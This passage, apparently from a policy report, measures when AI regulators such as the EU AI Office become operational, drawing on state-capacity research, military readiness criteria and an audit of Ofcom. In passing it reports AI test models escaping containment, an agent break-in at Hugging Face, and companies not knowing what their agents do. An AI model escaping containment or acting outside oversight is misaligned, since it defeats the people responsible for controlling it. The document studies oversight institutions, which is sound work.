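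One case is a weak basis for a forecast, and there are reasons to expect the AI Office to be slower. Christoph notes that the team behind the Digital Services Act was larger and could draw on years of competition cases. The X case also had no close counterpart to the dispute over whether the AI Act covers escaped test models. But the Office could fine a company fairly quickly for ignoring a letter, since it would only have to show that the company received the letter and did not answer it properly. A first fine may well show only that a regulator can win its easiest case. The X fine concerned misleading paid checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, while the harder questions about illegal content stayed open.

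If fines are a poor measure of whether a quiet regulator is deterring anyone, it would help to know first whether the regulator looks for breaches. An office that chooses companies to check, without waiting for complaints, and finds few breaches has some evidence that companies obey. If it has not checked, a lack of recorded breaches is not evidence that they do. Mätzler describes the channels the AI Office has opened for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. The number of complaints will be informative only if people know about the channels and the Office follows up on what it receives, conditions that New York's department could not have claimed to meet.

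Better evidence would come from what companies do after the regulator contacts them. The August letters allow a rough test. More than 30 companies had published no detailed summary of their training data when the Office wrote to them. The summaries are public, so if the Commission releases the names, anyone can count how many of these companies have published one six months or a year later. If most of them have, and similar companies that received no letter have not, the letters probably worked. The comparison matters because some companies might publish anyway, either because customers ask for the summary or because they had nearly finished it. If hardly any have published and the Office does nothing more, the result would be hard to describe as deterrence.

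An outside check is also useful, as the Comptroller's audit was in New York. The early evidence about the AI Office is mixed on this point. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to it, and Virkkunen said in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and still lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. While the Office relies on journalists to learn of some break-ins, it cannot yet treat a month without reports as a sign that nothing went wrong. But it did write to both companies to ask what it had missed, which the department in New York apparently never did with the employers on its list.

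## How state-capacity research measures whether an institution works

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Political scientists who study it were debating how to tell whether a government body works long before anyone proposed an AI regulator. Most agree that having a law and an office is not enough, as New York's hiring-algorithm law illustrates. They disagree about what to look at instead, and a test that suits a school system may not suit a two-year-old regulator.

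### Four ways to judge a government

Much of the recent debate starts from *What Is Governance?* (2013) by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. He defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic, and described four ways to measure it.

Procedural measures record how an administration is organised. The German sociologist Max Weber listed the features of a modern bureaucracy, including a clear hierarchy, a defined area of responsibility for each office, and recruitment by technical qualification. An outsider can check most of these from documents. But a government can recruit on merit and still get very little done. Weber's list also leaves out enforcement power.

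Measures of state capacity cover a government's resources and the professionalism of its officials. Researchers most often use tax revenue, because collecting taxes takes an able administration and the money then pays for other work. But a government can choose to collect little. The United States collected far more during the two world wars than in peacetime, so its peacetime taxes understate what it could raise. Governments can also waste money, and one poor state in north-eastern Brazil governed well with very little. Fukuyama therefore wanted to know how well educated and professional the officials are, as well as how much revenue the state collects.

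Output measures record what the public gets, such as literacy, health or safe streets.

The fourth measure is autonomy, which depends on how many instructions politicians give an agency and how detailed they are. With too little autonomy, officials must follow detailed or contradictory orders and cannot use their judgement. Fukuyama's example is Amtrak, the American passenger railway, which could become profitable if Congress did not make it serve thinly populated areas. With too much autonomy, an agency sets its own goals, as the armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan did before the world wars. The best level lies in between and rises with capacity, so an agency full of trained professionals should have much more freedom than one full of incompetent political appointees, which needs strict rules.

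Fukuyama recommended judging agencies by capacity and autonomy together. Public debate about AI institutions has mostly been about capacity, especially headcount. Headcount leaves out facts that bear on autonomy, such as CAISI's director losing the job after four days. The AI Act also gives the Commission a long list of tasks with deadlines, so the AI Office has less room to set its own priorities than one would expect from its headcount.

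### The argument over outputs

Fukuyama rejected output measures mainly because results depend on the society as well as on the government. In the 1960s the Coleman Report, a large study of American schools, found that pupils' results depended much more on their families and friends than on what the public sector put into education. Two equally able regulators can likewise get different results if one faces a better-organised industry.

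He also thought outputs are hard to measure. Judging schools by test scores encourages teachers to teach to the test, and the time a case takes to reach trial doesn't measure the quality of the justice. A good result may also come from unacceptable methods, as when a police state reduces street crime by torturing suspects. He preferred to treat outputs as something the quality of government might help explain.

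Critics replied that this leaves out what governments are for. In *Good Governance Means Performance and Results* (2014), Robert Rotberg argued that researchers should measure the services governments actually deliver, instead of rating countries on impressions of their autonomy or impartiality. In *Assessing Governance*, Boardman (2014) wanted scholars of public administration to study policy outcomes in areas where their knowledge of organisations and management would help. Andrews (2014) also started from what governments do, and treated their internal arrangements as means to those ends. Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013) recorded another complaint, that Fukuyama ignored governance by private actors. That omission matters for AI because developers carry out many of the safety tests themselves.

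In *How can we measure state capacity?*, a World Bank blog post, the officials Nick Manning and Jordan Holt sided with Fukuyama. They argued that a service's quality is what it contributes to the final result, and that this contribution is notoriously hard to separate from other influences. They also did not want to count laws and organisation charts, because governments would then copy whatever earned a good score. Their example was fiscal rules, numerical limits on budgets that many governments had adopted with at best a marginal effect on their behaviour. Their project instead collected about 100 indicators of how central agencies work in practice, in areas such as tax and procurement.

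An AI institute that tests models for years without influencing anyone has not achieved much, however good its staff are. But governments care most about avoiding rare disasters, and the absence of a disaster, like the absence of fines, reveals little about whether a regulator works. Researchers can learn more from outcomes closer to the institution's own work, such as whether a developer fixed a weakness that testers found.

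### What a state has and what it achieves

*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2017) argues that research on state capacity is often circular. If researchers call a state capable because it has become rich, they cannot then use its capacity to explain its wealth. The paper avoids this by separating the resources a state deploys from what it achieves with them. The resources are mainly money, skilled people and information, which the state uses to make coercion, economic incentives and persuasion more effective as policy instruments.

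Some state-capacity researchers define capacity as how strongly a state's policies cause the outcomes it intends. If two governments adopt the same policy for the same purpose, the one with more capacity is more likely to succeed. A good outcome is therefore evidence of capacity only if it would not have happened without the policy.

Their account of coercion can be written as an inequality. A person obeys a rule if

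*u(obey) > u(disobey) − u(punishment)*

where *u* is how much the person values each result. When the punishment is uncertain, its likelihood matters as well as its size. Suppose a small supplier of general-purpose models faces a maximum fine of €15 million and could save €3 million by ignoring a duty. If it thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying the full fine, the expected cost is €1.5 million, so ignoring the duty pays. Obeying becomes cheaper once the chance rises above one in five. The legislature sets the €15 million, but the chance of paying depends on whether the regulator has the people and information to find the breach and prove it. The sum leaves out reputation and other motives, but it shows why the same power to fine can be worth a lot or almost nothing.

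Lindvall and Teorell also separate capacity from legitimacy, which they describe as an internal motivation to obey. A developer that publishes safety documents because it considers the rule fair might have done the same under a much weaker regulator, so its compliance is poor evidence of the regulator's power.

This is the most exact definition of a working institution in this literature, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without the regulator, so a researcher needs a comparison group, as with the AI Office's August letters. A new institution may also have adopted only one or two policies, and its aims may be too vague to define success.

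### One score for a whole country

Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, estimate each state's general capacity from many imperfect signs of it. They do not try to measure the effect of particular policies. They define capacity as the ability to perform a modern state's core functions, such as defence, internal order, basic administration and raising revenue, and divide it into three dimensions: the ability to tax, to use force and to administer.

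Their method is a latent variable model. A latent variable is one that nobody can observe directly but that influences things people can observe, as a pupil's mathematical ability influences the answers to many exam questions. In its simplest form, such a model states that

*x = a + bθ + e*

Here *x* is a country's value on one indicator in one year, and *θ* is its unobserved capacity that year. *a* is the indicator's expected level when *θ* is zero, *b* is how strongly the indicator rises or falls with capacity, and *e* covers everything else, including measurement error. Each indicator has its own *a* and *b*, but all the indicators for a country in a given year share the same *θ*. Indicators that move closely with the others have more influence on the estimate of *θ*.

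*The State Capacity Dataset* lists the model's 21 indicators. The model's estimates come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a Bayesian technique in which a computer draws many possible values for the unknown quantities and favours those that fit the data. This produces a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each country. The three dimensions were strongly related, which supports combining them into a single score. The scores cover 1960 to 2015.

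Such a score is useful for comparing countries over decades but of little use for judging one new agency, because it averages over an entire state and agencies within a state differ a great deal. Fukuyama cites a study by Katherine Bersch, Sérgio Praça and Matthew Taylor, who developed capacity measures for more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies. A national average would miss the "islands of excellence" within the Brazilian state. He also doubts that China's place in the 60th percentile for government effectiveness, in a World Bank index, means anything, because some Chinese authorities perform far better than others. Hanson and Sigman also score states, and the AI Office belongs to the European Union, which is not a state.

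Hanson and Sigman did not measure capacity function by function because a weak agency may reflect either the state's inability or its leaders' priorities, and a score for each function would mix the two. CAISI's budget of about $10 million obviously reflects priorities, since the United States could afford much more. Estimating how fast a government could build an AI institution requires separating inability from unwillingness. The distinction matters less for judging whether the institution works today, because an evaluator that lacks money for political reasons still cannot run the tests.

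### Letters to streets that do not exist

The most direct way to find out whether an office performs a function is to give it a task and observe the result. Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014), in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, did this with post offices in 159 countries.

Between December 2010 and February 2011, the researchers posted ten letters to each country, two to each of its five largest cities. The city and any postcode were real, but the business and the street were invented. If they had used a false house number on a real street, a postman might have delivered the letter nearby, and they could not have distinguished that from a letter being thrown away. Each envelope had an American return address and a request to send the letter back if it was undeliverable. It held a single sheet of paper, so that nobody would be tempted to look for valuables.

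All the countries had signed the same postal convention, which required them to return undeliverable letters within a month of arrival. The sending country paid for the return, and neither cost nor bribery could easily explain a failure to return them.

| Countries | Letters returned | Returned within 90 days | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 159 | 59% | 35% | 228 |
| High-income | 85% | 60% | 126 |
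| Low-income | 32% | 9% | 336 |

Twenty-one countries, among them Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Algeria, returned all ten letters. Another 16, including Russia, Egypt and Ghana, returned none. All of these countries had the same obligations on paper, which is strong evidence that you cannot tell what an institution does from its formal rules.

How efficient a postal service looks also depends on the endpoint. In the country results that Chong and colleagues published, nine of the ten letters to the United Kingdom came back, but only two within 90 days. The researchers calculated the average of 228 days by treating every missing letter as if it had arrived on the last day of the study, about fourteen months after the first posting. Leaving out the missing letters would reduce the average to roughly 97 days and exclude the worst post offices.

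The experiment also offers some evidence on Fukuyama's doubt about whether good procedures produce good results. Equipment and technology, such as postcode databases that include street names, explained about 30 per cent of the variation between countries. Professional administration was also associated with better performance. An increase in the index of professional bureaucracy as large as the gap between India and Japan was associated with roughly twice the output per postal worker, while relative pay made no clear difference. Chong and colleagues warn that these comparisons between countries at one time do not prove cause, since something else about a country could improve both its management and its postal service.

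Ten letters per country is also a small sample. If five came back, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent, so the group averages are much more reliable than the result for any one country. Returning a letter is also an easy task that nobody opposes. A regulator has to act against companies that have lawyers and may prefer to hide the facts, and a post office's punctuality is not evidence that a regulator can do that.

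The method could still help study AI regulation, because the AI Act also gives the same duties to many administrations. A researcher could send an identical complaint to the responsible authority in every member state and record who answers, how quickly, and whether the answer is right. The auditors' test calls in New York were a small version of this. Such a test would show which authorities respond properly to complaints, but not which could win a case.

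### Copying the form, and carrying too much

Governments often keep relying on rules alone, even though identical rules can produce such different results. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study public administration in developing countries, have tried to explain why. In *Building State Capability* (2017) and earlier papers, they call the pattern "isomorphic mimicry". Isomorphic means having the same shape, and mimicry comes from biology, where a harmless snake gains protection by looking like a venomous one.

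An organisation can gain from looking like one that works. Ministers, lenders and donors can see a new law or agency within months, while a real improvement takes years and is hard to prove, so they reward the visible change. Officials who produce it get money and approval, and those who try to improve the actual work get little extra. This can go on for a long time without anyone intending to deceive.

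Uganda is one of the examples Andrews has used. Around 2010 Global Integrity, an organisation that rated countries' safeguards against corruption, gave Uganda's laws almost full marks but scored their use in practice at about half. In 2012 the country's auditor general reported that officials in the prime minister's office had diverted about €12 million of foreign aid, and several European governments suspended payments. But the auditor general's office was one of the formal safeguards, and it had found the fraud. Safeguards existed only on paper in one part of the government but worked in another, so "mimicry" describes a particular function better than a whole country.

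Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock use "premature load bearing" for a different failure, in which an organisation is given a task before it is strong enough to do it. They compare this to driving heavy lorries over a bridge before the concrete has set. The organisation fails at the task and can also end up weaker, because its staff learn to evade the rules or falsify records.

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, reports an experiment in Rajasthan, India, that fits this description, although it took place before the term existed. Government nurses were often absent from rural health centres. A local charity began to record their attendance, and the district health administration agreed to cut the pay of those who were absent most. Attendance rose sharply at first. Within months, however, the administration was letting nurses claim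 more and more "exempt days", and after about eighteen months the scheme had no effect. An evaluation that ended in the first few months would have found that the system worked. It is less certain that the administration was too weak to enforce the scheme, since its officials may have preferred not to punish their colleagues.

That doubt points to a general weakness in both ideas. People tend to apply them after something has gone wrong, concluding that an agency that failed was a mimic or had taken on too much, and that neither was true of one that succeeded. To make a prediction, a researcher would need to say beforehand which signs of function are missing or how much work the organisation can handle.

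A second objection is that copying can be a reasonable way to begin. Philipp Krause argued in *Of Institutions and Butterflies* (2013) that isomorphism, or copying the form of other institutions, is not necessarily bad in developing countries. The AI Office's history gives his argument some support. In February 2024 the office existed legally but had no law to enforce, and a sceptic could have called it a copy of a regulator. Two and a half years later it was sending binding demands to companies.

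Organisations also become stronger by doing difficult work. The British institute developed much better tests as it worked, though in 2026 it failed to contain one of them. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock advise giving an organisation specific problems and increasing the difficulty in small steps, rather than waiting until it is perfect. The staged application of the AI Act resembles this, but the stages follow dates set in law, and nobody had to show that the authorities could manage one stage before the next began.

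### Independence on paper and in practice

Research on regulators' independence compares law with practice more systematically. Governments often promise that a regulator will decide cases without political interference, and they write protections into its statute.

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built an index of these protections and, in 2005, compared regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. He read the laws for features such as how long the agency's head serves, who can dismiss them, where the budget comes from, and whether a minister can overturn decisions. He scored each agency from zero (no formal independence) to one (full formal independence). The index is consistent and fairly easy to check, since anyone can read the same laws.

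In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti tested whether such scores match how independent agencies are in practice. He studied the independence of 16 western European agencies from both politicians and the companies they regulated. He found that formal independence, meaning the protection an agency has in law, was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators, and the number of political actors able to block a change in the law all mattered.

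Sixteen agencies are too few to show how common each pattern is, and independence in practice is harder to measure than the wording of a statute. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge a new AI regulator by its founding law, particularly because an agency's age was one of the factors that mattered. The AI Office would score low on Gilardi's index because it is part of the Commission, whose political leaders are responsible for its decisions. How independent it is in practice will become clearer when it has to decide a case against a company that those leaders, or a foreign government, would rather leave alone.

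### Sorting the seven milestones

This research suggests four kinds of evidence about an institution. *Form* is what the institution is on paper, including its powers. *Resources* are the people, money, equipment and information it can use. *Activity* is what it does. *Effect* is what other people do differently because of it. The seven milestones fit into these categories as follows.

| Kind of evidence | Milestones | What remains unknown |
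|---|---|---|
| Form | announcement, enactment, entry into force | whether anyone can do the work |
| Resources | staffing | whether the staff do it |
| Activity | first guidance, first evaluation, first enforcement | whether anyone outside behaves differently |
| Effect | none of the seven | whether the change lasts |

The main weakness of milestones as evidence is that an institution can reach all seven without changing what any company does, as the empty cell in the last row shows. First enforcement comes closest to showing an effect, because a company that answers a binding request is doing something the regulator made it do. The insider trading study also found that investors' behaviour changed at the first prosecution. But a date only marks when the institution acted. Establishing an effect requires Lindvall and Teorell's test, which compares what happened with what would have happened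 otherwise.

An institution does not have to meet these categories in order. The British institute was very active with very little legal form, while many countries had insider trading laws but little activity under them. None of the milestones measures autonomy, so a researcher who cares about it has to record it separately, for instance by noting who can dismiss the institution's head and whether anyone has done so.

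Two proposals from 2026 would add detail that the milestones lack. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) classify the binding status of each AI policy document as in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory, proposed or absent. In the EU, the original bans would count as in effect and the postponed duties for high-risk systems as enacted but not yet applicable. The classification also separates a duty on an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. For example, North Carolina's framework for responsible use directs agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but states that it creates no enforceable right. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues examined 49 documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. They found that North Carolina's duties to keep track of its own AI systems were in effect, while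 specific means of challenging those systems were still advisory.

The method needs no data on outcomes, so it can assess a policy before the policy has had time to work. Without that data, however, it measures only the policy's form. This gives more detail than a date of enactment but doesn't show whether anyone complies. Gaikwad and colleagues cite an earlier review in which public records confirmed the implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements. Some of the others may have been implemented without leaving a public record.

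Liu (2026) proposes measuring response time in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*. The paper is about robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body, but its indicators would apply more widely. One is how long institutions take to begin a substantive response after verifying a sign of trouble. A response is substantive if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, starts a funded programme of adjustment, or delivers material support to those affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count as substantive responses.

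This definition would require observers to establish details that news reports leave vague. On 6 November 2026, more than three months after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's escapes. The period being measured ended that day if the questions were part of a formal review, but was still running in early December if they were informal.

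Liu adds that an institution's response times mean little without a measure of the share of events it detects, because it can react quickly to the few it sees and miss the rest. Since the Commission learned of some AI incidents only from the press, an average response time based on known incidents could make the Office look faster than it is.

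## Readiness tests set before an institution opens

Anyone who decides in hindsight when an institution became operational can choose the milestone that suits their argument. Some governments limit that choice by specifying in advance what an institution must have or be able to do, and who will confirm it. Armed forces, EU legislators, public auditors and forecasters all have ways of doing this, and each method prevents a different mistake.

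### Two stages in the US military

When the US armed forces build a new unit or field new equipment, they usually set two thresholds. At initial operational capability, a unit has the minimum it needs to carry out its basic missions. At full operational capability, every unit due to receive the people or equipment has them and can use and maintain them. Neither term has a standard checklist, so officials write separate criteria for each programme, and a senior commander typically declares them met. Having two thresholds lets a unit start work early without officials claiming that it is complete.

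The 24th Air Force, which was responsible for the air force's cyberspace operations, followed this method closely. According to the U.S. Air Force's *24th Air Force achieves full operational capability* (2010), a directive required the unit to carry out all its responsibilities in support of other commanders, operate with its full structure of three wings, and pass a readiness assessment ordered by its parent command. It passed on 11 September 2010, and the head of the parent command declared full capability on 1 October.

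US Cyber Command, which directs military operations in computer networks, had a deadline as well as criteria. It was due to reach initial capability in October 2009 and full capability no later than October 2010. It did not reach initial capability until 21 May 2010 because confirming its general took longer than expected.

In September 2010 General Kevin Chilton, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, advised the Secretary of Defense not to declare full capability on 1 October for Cyber Command, which was under him. His memo, *Full Operational Capability (FOC) of US Cyber Command (USCYBERCOM)* (2010), lists six missions, from running and defending military networks to attacking an enemy's. Chilton accepted that the headquarters staff was ready, but he did not think Cyber Command could carry out the missions. Its commander lacked some of the legal authority he needed, and there were too few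 cyber forces for three of the six missions, including attack. Chilton wanted to wait until Cyber Command could do the work "with acceptable risk".

The Defense Department declared full operational capability about six weeks later. Its announcement, carried in Engadget's *US Cyber Command achieves 'full operational capability,' international cyberbullies be warned* (2010), listed setting up a joint operations centre and taking over the staff and functions of two older organisations among the critical tasks. Chilton had already said that the command had set up the centre and absorbed one of those organisations. The command may have received more authority in those six weeks, but it probably did not acquire the missing forces, because the department did not plan its 133 cyber mission teams until 2012 and began building them in 2013.

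According to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*, those teams all reached initial capability in 2016 and full capability in May 2018. The command had been declared "fully operational" more than seven years earlier, but that declaration was mostly about a headquarters, while the later one was about the people who carry out the missions. Neither declaration marks the start of the work, because the teams were already conducting operations while they were being built up.

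The criteria in 2018 were more demanding. U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber Mission Force achieves Full Operational Capability* (2018) reports that each team needed an approved concept of operation and a high percentage of trained and certified staff, and had to perform its mission under stress in a simulation. Yet the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *DOD Training* (2019) that by November 2018 many of the teams no longer had all the trained people they needed. The armed services had moved people between teams, which weakened the teams they left. Security clearances were slow, and a busy schedule of operations left little time for training. Cyber Command's leaders had also put meeting the 1 October 2018 deadline for full capability ahead of readiness.

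The public version of the audit omits the number of teams below standard, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem was. A team could meet every criterion on the day of its assessment and be short of staff a few months later, and the declaration would still stand. Navy officials had acknowledged something like this when their 40 teams qualified ahead of schedule. They told Souvannason that the status did not measure overall combat readiness (*Navy Cyber Mission Force Teams Achieve Full Operational Capability*).

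Cyber Command's rules partly deal with this by requiring a team to recertify every two years, or sooner if at least half its people have changed. To get the best training rating, a team must complete an evaluated exercise or operation at least every 12 months. The command also began to track individuals so that it could see when someone changed teams. According to GAO, in June 2018 it still had no plan for independent assessors to judge the teams' collective training.

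### Legal establishment and the start of operations in the EU

EU legislators often distinguish between existing and operating in an institution's founding law. The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates and prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, is an example. Its founding regulation entered into force in November 2017, but the office could not open a case until the European Commission had set a starting date. The Commission could act only on a proposal from the European Chief Prosecutor, and the date had to be at least three years after the regulation entered into force.

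The office started work on 1 June 2021, about half a year after the earliest date the law allowed. Some participating member states had been slow to nominate the prosecutors who would handle cases in their national courts, and Slovenia had still not nominated any when the office opened. The office could still prosecute offences committed during the delay, because its jurisdiction covered offences committed since November 2017.

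This arrangement prevents a new body from receiving cases before its head thinks it can handle them. Its weakness is that the law did not specify in detail what "ready" meant. A cautious chief prosecutor could have waited for Slovenia, and a Commission under political pressure might have preferred an earlier date.

The Anti-Money Laundering Authority has fixed dates instead. The EU established it in law in June 2024, and it took up most of its tasks in July 2025. In 2027 it is due to select about 40 high-risk banks and other financial companies, and in January 2028 it should begin to supervise them directly. This gives it time to recruit, write technical standards and learn about the companies. Whether the authority is operational in 2026 depends on the task, since it can already draft rules and coordinate national supervisors but does not yet supervise any companies directly.

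Fixed dates give companies and officials more certainty, but they arrive whether or not the institution is ready, which is why EU legislators had to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission could wait to open the prosecutor's office without asking the legislators to change the law. But an institution whose start depends on its own readiness has less reason to hurry.

### An audit of Ofcom before it had its powers

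In all these cases, the people who declared an institution ready were responsible for building it. Britain had an outside body check Ofcom, the communications regulator that the government had chosen to enforce the Online Safety Act. The act requires websites and apps to protect users from illegal content and children from other harmful material. Ofcom began preparing in 2020, and Parliament passed the act in October 2023. Three months earlier, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, published its assessment of the preparations.

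The National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) adapts criteria the office normally applies to existing regulators. Its auditors asked whether the planned rules were clear and robust, whether Ofcom was working out where it might need to intervene, and whether its interventions would be proportionate and timely. They also asked whether there were arrangements to report performance, evaluate results and work with other organisations. The auditors read board minutes, budgets and risk reports, and interviewed officials, other regulators and companies such as Google, Meta and OnlyFans.

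They concluded that Ofcom had made a "good start" and had done what it reasonably could by then. In March 2023 it had 346 people working on online safety, almost exactly the number it had planned for in 2020. But it had just raised its estimate of the staff it needed to more than 450, partly because Parliament and the government kept adding duties to the bill. It therefore had about three-quarters of the staff it now expected to need. Many of the early recruits were policy and corporate staff, and Ofcom intended to retrain some of the policy staff as supervisors later.

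The auditors' warnings were more informative than their overall verdict:

- Ofcom had to produce more than 40 codes, guides and other regulatory documents, and it could not enforce the duties until the relevant ones were ready. It did not expect the whole system to be fully operational before 2025.
- The government had announced more significant amendments at the end of June 2023, and Ofcom had yet to work out what staff and research they would require.
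- Ofcom expected to spend £169 million by March 2025, but the government had not yet agreed to the last £66 million.
- The law could cover more than 100,000 services, most of them run from abroad by companies with no presence in Britain. Ofcom planned to supervise about 20 closely and to monitor the rest mostly with automated tools that it was still developing.
- There was little reliable data on how much harm people were suffering before the law, so it would be hard to show later that the law had reduced it.

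Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (2023) followed up the audit that December by questioning Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, and senior civil servants. In its later report, the committee agreed that Ofcom had made a good start but warned that people might not notice a difference online for years, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety super-complaints and other developments*.

### What happened when Ofcom began to fine companies

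The first of Ofcom's codes became enforceable in March 2025. On 13 October 2025, almost two years after the act became law, Ofcom (2025) announced a £20,000 fine against the message board 4chan, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan had ignored two requests, for its assessment of the risks from illegal content and for its revenue. The case was easy to win because Ofcom did not have to prove that anything on the site was illegal.

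Ofcom was already getting results without fines. It had opened 21 investigations by then, and two file-sharing services under scrutiny had installed software that detects known images of child sexual abuse. Four others had blocked British users, and Ofcom closed those cases.

By the autumn of 2026 Ofcom had fined 11 companies a total of about £7 million, according to LBC's *Ofcom 'chasing down' unpaid social media fines*, but only two had paid. One of the unpaid fines was under appeal and another was not yet due. In a radio interview, Dawes said nine of the 11 had either introduced the required protections or left the British market. LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* reported that she listed three services to members of Parliament that were still available without having dealt with the risks, which would leave eight. By either count, most of the fined companies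 had changed what they offered in Britain even though most of the fines were unpaid.

The auditors had been right to worry about foreign companies. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that it can be particularly hard to recover money from overseas sites with no British assets (Griffiths, 2026). Ofcom can ask a court to cut a site off from British users or income, but not solely because its owner has failed to pay a fine, and it wants Parliament to change that.

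This is a limit of the law more than a failure of preparation. Ofcom could have hired everyone it wanted by 2023 and still been unable to collect money from a company abroad. An early audit is useful for finding such limits while there is still time to change the bill, provided somebody acts on the findings. It is less useful for predicting how well staff will handle a real case. The auditors looked at plans, people and computer systems, but there were not yet any investigations under the new law for them to examine.

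### How forecasting questions settle unclear cases

Forecasters have to define an event before it happens, or nobody can score their predictions. On Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, each question has resolution criteria, which state what counts as a yes, and often fine print for awkward cases. The site can resolve a question as ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if it turns out to be badly specified.

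Suppose forecasters had been given the question of whether the European Commission would "investigate OpenAI under the AI Act" before November 2026. October's headlines about the requests for information would have made the answer yes if the rule accepted credible media reports, but the answer would have been no if the Commission had to announce the opening of proceedings. Forecasters who agreed completely about what the AI Office was doing could therefore have given very different probabilities.

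A careful question would specify whether a request for information counts, which source will be used to settle the answer, and which date applies if the Commission takes a decision in October but publishes it in November. A question that runs for several years also needs a rule about successor bodies, since the British and American institutes have both changed their names. People who stand to lose points have a good reason to look for such gaps early and ask the author to close them. This rarely happens when a minister promises that a regulator will be "up and running" by the spring.

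Setting a readiness test in advance prevents people from changing the definition once they know the result, but the definition can still miss what is important. For example, a £20,000 fine for unanswered letters would have settled a question about Ofcom's first fine under the Online Safety Act, whether or not Ofcom collected the money. A forecaster more interested in deterrence could have asked how many of the first ten fined companies would pay, or how many would change their services within a year.

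### A worked definition for testing models before release

The definition of "operational" below combines these methods and covers one function, testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) before release. No government has adopted it as a standard. It takes its named criteria and expiry date from the military, its distinction between existing and operating from EU law, its outside check from the audit of Ofcom, and its treatment of unclear cases from forecasting.

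A public body is operational for this function from the date on which an outside verifier confirms that it meets all the following conditions:

- *Access.* A law or signed agreements require at least three frontier developers to supply each new model 30 days or more before release. They must supply the version they intend to release and one with weakened safeguards. No developer can end an agreement with less than six months' notice.
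- *Staff.* The body has enough people in post, with any security clearances they need, to test two models at once. Vacancies, part-time advisers and people on loan for the trial do not count.
- *Procedure.* Before the trial, the body has written down which dangers it will test for, how it will contain the model, which results would be alarming and whom it would tell.
- *Completed trial.* The body has followed that procedure from start to finish on an unreleased model, and has given its findings to the developer and the government before release.
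- *Time limit.* It finished within 30 days of receiving the model. Its operational status lapses if it goes 12 months without completing another such test, or if half the testers leave.
- *Outside verifier.* An auditor who answers to the legislature has inspected the records, observed part of the trial and published a conclusion. The auditor may keep dangerous details secret but must say which conditions the body met.

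The numbers are matters of judgement. A government that expects five large releases a month would need more than two teams, and 30 days may be too short for some biological tests. Setting the numbers before the trial matters more than getting everyone to agree on them.

The British institute would do well on some of these conditions, since it already tests unreleased models and can report within days. But after its containment failure in 2026, a verifier should have suspended its operational status until the institute had repaired the procedure. The AI Office has much stronger legal access but no publicly known evaluation, so it would not yet meet the trial condition. The definition deliberately excludes the ability to stop a release, which is a separate function and would need its own test.

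### How an institution could game the test

A body could most easily game its trial by choosing a convenient model, such as a small update from the most cooperative developer, in a month when nothing else was due. It would then learn little about how it would cope with a new system from a secretive developer. The verifier could prevent this by choosing the model from those due for release and giving little notice. Developers might resist because a surprise trial could disrupt a launch, so the access agreements would have to provide for such trials.

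A body could also keep its procedure so narrow that it is sure to finish on time, since even ten questions about chemistry would technically count as a completed test. To guard against this, the verifier could plant a weakness, for example by asking a developer to supply a model with a hidden flaw, and see whether the testers find it. The researchers who posted letters to invented addresses likewise knew the correct result in advance. Testers might still concentrate on the kinds of flaws that verifiers tend to plant, so the flaws would have to vary.

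Staff numbers can be manipulated. The American cyber teams were weakened when people were counted towards one team and then moved to another. Checking a list of names again a few months later, without warning, would catch most of this. The 12-month expiry is a limited safeguard, because a body could assemble a good team once a year.

Developers can exploit the definition of release as well. A company might supply one version for testing and release a slightly different one, or call a launch to thousands of business customers a "limited preview" rather than a release. The agreements should define release as the first use by anyone outside the company other than the testers, and require the developer to report later changes that could affect the test results. This definition still excludes models that the company uses only internally, which may also be dangerous.

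If a compulsory testing law takes effect only when the evaluator is ready, as OpenAI has proposed for the United States, ministers who dislike the law can delay it by leaving posts at the evaluator empty, and developers could delay it by being slow to sign access agreements. A partial remedy is to set a final date on which the verifier must publish the unmet conditions and who is responsible for each. This would not fill the empty posts, but it would make it harder to present a decision not to fund the institution as a technical delay.

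## How the endpoint changes the calculated lead time

A readiness test fixes the endpoint in advance. Most AI institutions have never had one, so anyone measuring how long they took to build has to choose an endpoint from the events that happened. The lead time is the time from the start date to that endpoint. For the AI Office, counting from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, it can be 33 months or more than 67, depending on the endpoint.

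### One office, many lead times

The table gives lead times in months as of 4 December 2026. "Over" marks a censored case, and "not applicable" marks an endpoint the body cannot reach.

| Endpoint | AI Office, from the AI Act's proposal (April 2021) | AI Office, from the decision creating it (January 2024) | British institute, from the taskforce's creation (April 2023) | American institute, from its announcement (November 2023) |
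|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision creating the AI Office | 33 | 0 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Founding law enters into force | 39 | 6 | not applicable | not applicable |
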